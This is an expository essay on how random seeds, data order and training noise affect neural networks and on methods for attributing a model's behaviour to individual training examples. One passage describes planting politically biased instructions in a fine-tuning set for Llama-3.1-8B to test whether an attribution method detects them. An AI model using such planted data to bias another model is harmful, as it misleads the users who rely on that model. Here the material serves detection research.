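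Most large language models are now trained without dropout. Their main training usually covers each text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorize it. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained on each text once were better without dropout at predicting text, at grammar and at answering questions about a passage. They were also easier to edit with one method for changing stored facts, perhaps because dropout encourages a network to store several copies of each fact. Dropout is still common when a model is trained on a small dataset many times, as in fine-tuning and in many image models. A causal model of a current large language model often needs no dropout masks, but it still needs the other noise from training.

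### Equally good models that disagree

Training changes the weights θ step by step:

- θ₀ = g(U). The program draws the initial weights using the noise U.
- θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (the average gradient on batch t). The gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on that batch of examples, and η sets the size of the step.

Two more noise variables determine each batch. One sets the order of the data, and the other sets the augmentation (random changes to the examples, such as flipping an image).

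Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured the effect of all this noise by training a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. The classifier had to identify the main object in tiny photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset. After 64 passes through the data, average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The most accurate run beat the least accurate by 1.4 points, a difference that many papers would count as progress.

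Almost all of this variation was luck with the particular test images. When Jordan split the test set in two, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. If each run's errors on different images are independent, and a share εᵢ of runs gets image i wrong, the variance of accuracy on n images should be

(1/n²) × the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all images.

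This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual value was 0.149. Jordan estimates from the small excess that the models' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photos had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. Trying many seeds and keeping the best would therefore have wasted computation.

Accuracy sometimes varies more between training runs. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large 1,000 times on a small dataset, its true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points across runs. For image classifiers trained on photos, the standard deviation was 0.26 points on sketches, compared with 0.03 on photos. So models that perform almost equally in testing may differ more on a different kind of data.

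Networks with equal accuracy can also disagree about individual cases. After 128 training passes, two CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Jordan then trained pairs with the same seed, but multiplied a single weight in one network by 1.001 at the start. These pairs disagreed on 5.14% of the images, so changing one weight had almost the same effect as changing the seed.

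We therefore can't divide the variation among its sources. Jordan gave the initial weights, data order and augmentation separate seeds. In training runs of 64 passes through the data, varying only the initial weights produced a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 for varying all three. Varying either of the other two sources alone had about the same effect. Each source alone can produce nearly all of the variation, so their shares would add up to about 300%. In short training runs, fixing two of the sources reduced the variation.

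The disagreement is a problem for people who rely on explanations of a model's decisions, such as a rejected loan applicant who is told what change to the application would have led to approval. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, found that such explanations failed up to 94% of the time on a model retrained with another seed or with one training example changed. Asking for a bigger change to the application didn't reliably help, because it could move the applicant closer to another boundary between approval and rejection. Black and colleagues recommend changes that lead to a confident approval in a region where the model's output varies slowly. An applicant who reapplies next year will probably face a retrained model, so a bank giving such advice should test it on models trained with several seeds.

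### The same model without one example

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish two questions about removing a training example. One asks how this particular model would have turned out, with the same initial weights and data order. The other asks how models trained without the example turn out on average over seeds. Most methods answer the second question, and they can't predict a single retrained model perfectly. If f is the result of retraining and f̂ is the prediction, then

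average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average f)² + variance of f over seeds.

A better method can reduce only the first term. Holding the seed fixed makes the second term 0, so perfect prediction becomes possible.

Using the same seed may not keep the batches the same after an example is deleted. Suppose a model trains on examples A to F in alphabetical order, in batches of two: AB, CD and EF. If we delete B, the batches become AC, DE and F, so every batch changes. If the program shuffles the data, the same seed can also produce a completely different order for five examples than for six. Jordan found that changing only the first batch had a similar effect to changing one weight, so the new order alone could make the retrained model as different as a new seed would.

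Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by keeping B in its place with a weight of 0, so it adds nothing to the gradient. The batches are then A, CD and EF. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) replaced a deleted image with a black one when they retrained image generators. This keeps the batches aligned, but the network still learns something from the black image. The random numbers for augmentation and dropout also need names, as in a replay, so that each stays with its example or unit.

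For some systems, though, a change in the later data is a real effect of the training example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers learners whose behaviour influences the data they receive later. A recommender system trained without one user's click might show different posts and so collect different clicks. Holding its later data fixed would leave out part of the first click's effect.

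A same-seed comparison can mislead even with perfect alignment. Suppose that the trained model classifies a certain photo correctly for 60% of seeds when example B is in the data and for 50% without it. If removing B scrambles training as thoroughly as changing one weight did, the two outcomes for each seed are practically independent, so the answer changes between right and wrong for 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of seeds. But an equally disruptive change that leaves the success rate at 60% would change the answer for 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of seeds. Even if this model would have got the photo wrong without B, the same may be true of almost any other example.

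Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, nevertheless predicts same-seed retraining very well. It works backwards through the training run to calculate how a slight change in each example's weight would have changed the final model, then extrapolates linearly to a weight of 0, which is equivalent to removing the example. They tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the training data. The correlation between the retrained models' predicted and actual errors was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, where the best earlier method reached 0.25, and 0.97 for fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B. The predictions got worse when they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the linear extrapolation is only accurate for small changes.

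This seems to contradict Jordan's results, but MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change roughly doubles its effect. Ordinary training often isn't smooth. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. Jordan found that changing a weight causes less disagreement the later in training it happens, so this remedy probably skips the most sensitive period. It also prevents MAGIC from estimating the effect of the data used in those first steps.

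With a perfect same-seed method, we could also find the average across seeds by applying it to many seeds and averaging the results. We couldn't work out the result for a particular seed from that average. Using MAGIC to find the average would take a lot of computation, because each test example requires about three to five times as much as training the model.

### Effects on the spread of models

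Measuring the average effect of one example can take thousands of training runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs, detecting an effect of 0.01 points would take about 3,500 runs with the example and 3,500 without it. Sharing seeds would save few runs if the paired runs soon diverge completely. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that this variation between runs explains much of the reported failure of influence scores to predict the result of removing one example and retraining. The scores may be reasonable estimates of a small average effect, but the change observed after a single retraining is mostly due to chance.

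Mlodozeniec and colleagues also propose measuring how a training example changes the whole distribution of models, not just its average. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing the point next to it shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from seed to seed. An analysis of averages alone would underrate the second point's influence. They also identified images of handwritten digits whose removal should change a prediction's variance but hardly affect its average, and retraining confirmed this.

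Mlodozeniec and colleagues also study influence functions, a standard shortcut that estimates an example's effect from the shape of the error around the trained weights. The usual derivation assumes that training always finds a single best set of weights, which is false for neural networks. They prove that, under weaker conditions, following an example's effect through every step of a long training run leads to nearly the same formula. Applying the formula to models trained with many different seeds therefore gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would produce. Like the average, the distribution of these models doesn't depend on how we pair the runs.

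### Influence as a hypothesis test

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show how unstable existing influence scores can be. They trained a digit classifier twice, swapping only the positions of two images of the same digit. One image got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

This instability matters to anyone who might be paid for their data according to its influence. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) examines such payments and cites *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) for the conclusion that reliable attribution is rare and that we should trust a score only if it is consistent across training noise.

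Panda and colleagues point out that even exact averages aren't always enough to rank examples. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in 10% of runs and otherwise does nothing, so the average effect is the same. Removing the first is better for someone who trains once and wants a dependable gain, but removing the second is better for someone who trains 20 models and keeps the best, because the probability that at least one model gets the larger gain is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

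They therefore define influence by how easily a statistical test could tell models trained with the example from models trained without it. A test can make two errors: a false alarm, with probability α, and a miss, with probability β. Their score is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. The score is the distance between two such curves that would be equally hard to tell apart. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test would detect the removal 26% of the time if μ is 1 and 91% of the time if μ is 3. Panda and colleagues prove that when training consists of many similar small steps, this one number describes the trade-off between the two errors, much as sums of many random numbers tend towards a bell curve.

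Measuring μ directly would require hundreds of training runs, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from a single run. At many points during training, it measures how much a step on a random batch would help with a chosen test question, once with the training example in the batch and once without. It then calculates how well a statistical test could distinguish the two sets of measurements.

To test this on a language model, they added 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden to a dataset, did the same for abortion, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. For Biden, f-INE ranked more than 60% of the biased instructions in the most influential 20% of examples, compared with 44% for an earlier method called LESS. One subtly biased story scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS. LESS compares only averages, and the story's effect was unusually strong at a few points in training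 but ordinary on average. Across three seeds, f-INE's scores varied 64% less than those of LESS.

The planted examples are good evidence that f-INE is useful for cleaning data, but it is less clear that its scores measure influence as the paper defines it. The definition compares separate training runs, while the algorithm compares steps within one run. The theorem connecting them gives only an upper limit on the influence over the whole run. The algorithm also tries many thresholds for the test and reports the largest score, which tends to exaggerate small effects. I trust the ranking more than the claim that a retrained model would differ by a particular amount.

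### Removing data by removing parts of the model

Dai and Gifford avoid retraining by designing a model from the start so that training examples can be deleted. They work with diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. In their causal model, the training data determine the weights, and the weights and the starting noise determine the image. To find out what the image would have been without a training example, we use the same noise with weights that the example never influenced.

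Their model is an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs it averages. Each network trains on a different part of the data. With four networks, for example, six training images can each go to a different pair:

| Image | Networks that train on it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 |
| E | 2 and 4 |
| F | 3 and 4 |

Switching off networks 1 and 2 removes all influence of image A. Every other image still has at least one network that trained on it. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, so 22 networks are enough for 705,432 images if each image goes to 11 of them.

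Reusing the noise is easier here than with text. The image has the same number of pixels and the process has the same number of steps whichever networks are on, so each random number applies to the same pixel at the same step. Dai and Gifford could therefore generate a counterfactual image for every training example and compare each with the original.

Any single deletion changed the result less as the training set grew. With small training sets, the most influential images tended to look like the generated one. With larger sets, removing even a very similar image often made no visible difference, so looking for similar images is a poor way to find influential ones. In one experiment with black-and-white digits, Dai and Gifford divided the training data into 190 groups. For 14 of 3,731 generated digits, removing any one group left every pixel the same. They call such images unattributable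 and suggest that they might escape existing copyright standards because the model could have made them without access to any particular work.

A large change is harder to interpret than no change. Deleting one image from the 22-network model switches off half of the networks, which differ from the rest in their random initial weights and in the other images they trained on. Some of the change would therefore happen even if the deleted image had no influence. Dai and Gifford could estimate how much by switching off sets of 11 networks that don't correspond to any image. Nearly all of the 705,432 possible sets would be available, since there are only 8,192 training images.

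An image may also depend on a work whose removal changes nothing, because the training data may contain copies. If two nearly identical photos are in different groups, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both would change the image a great deal. Dai and Gifford tested only one deletion at a time, so an artist whose picture appears twice in the data could seem to have contributed nothing.
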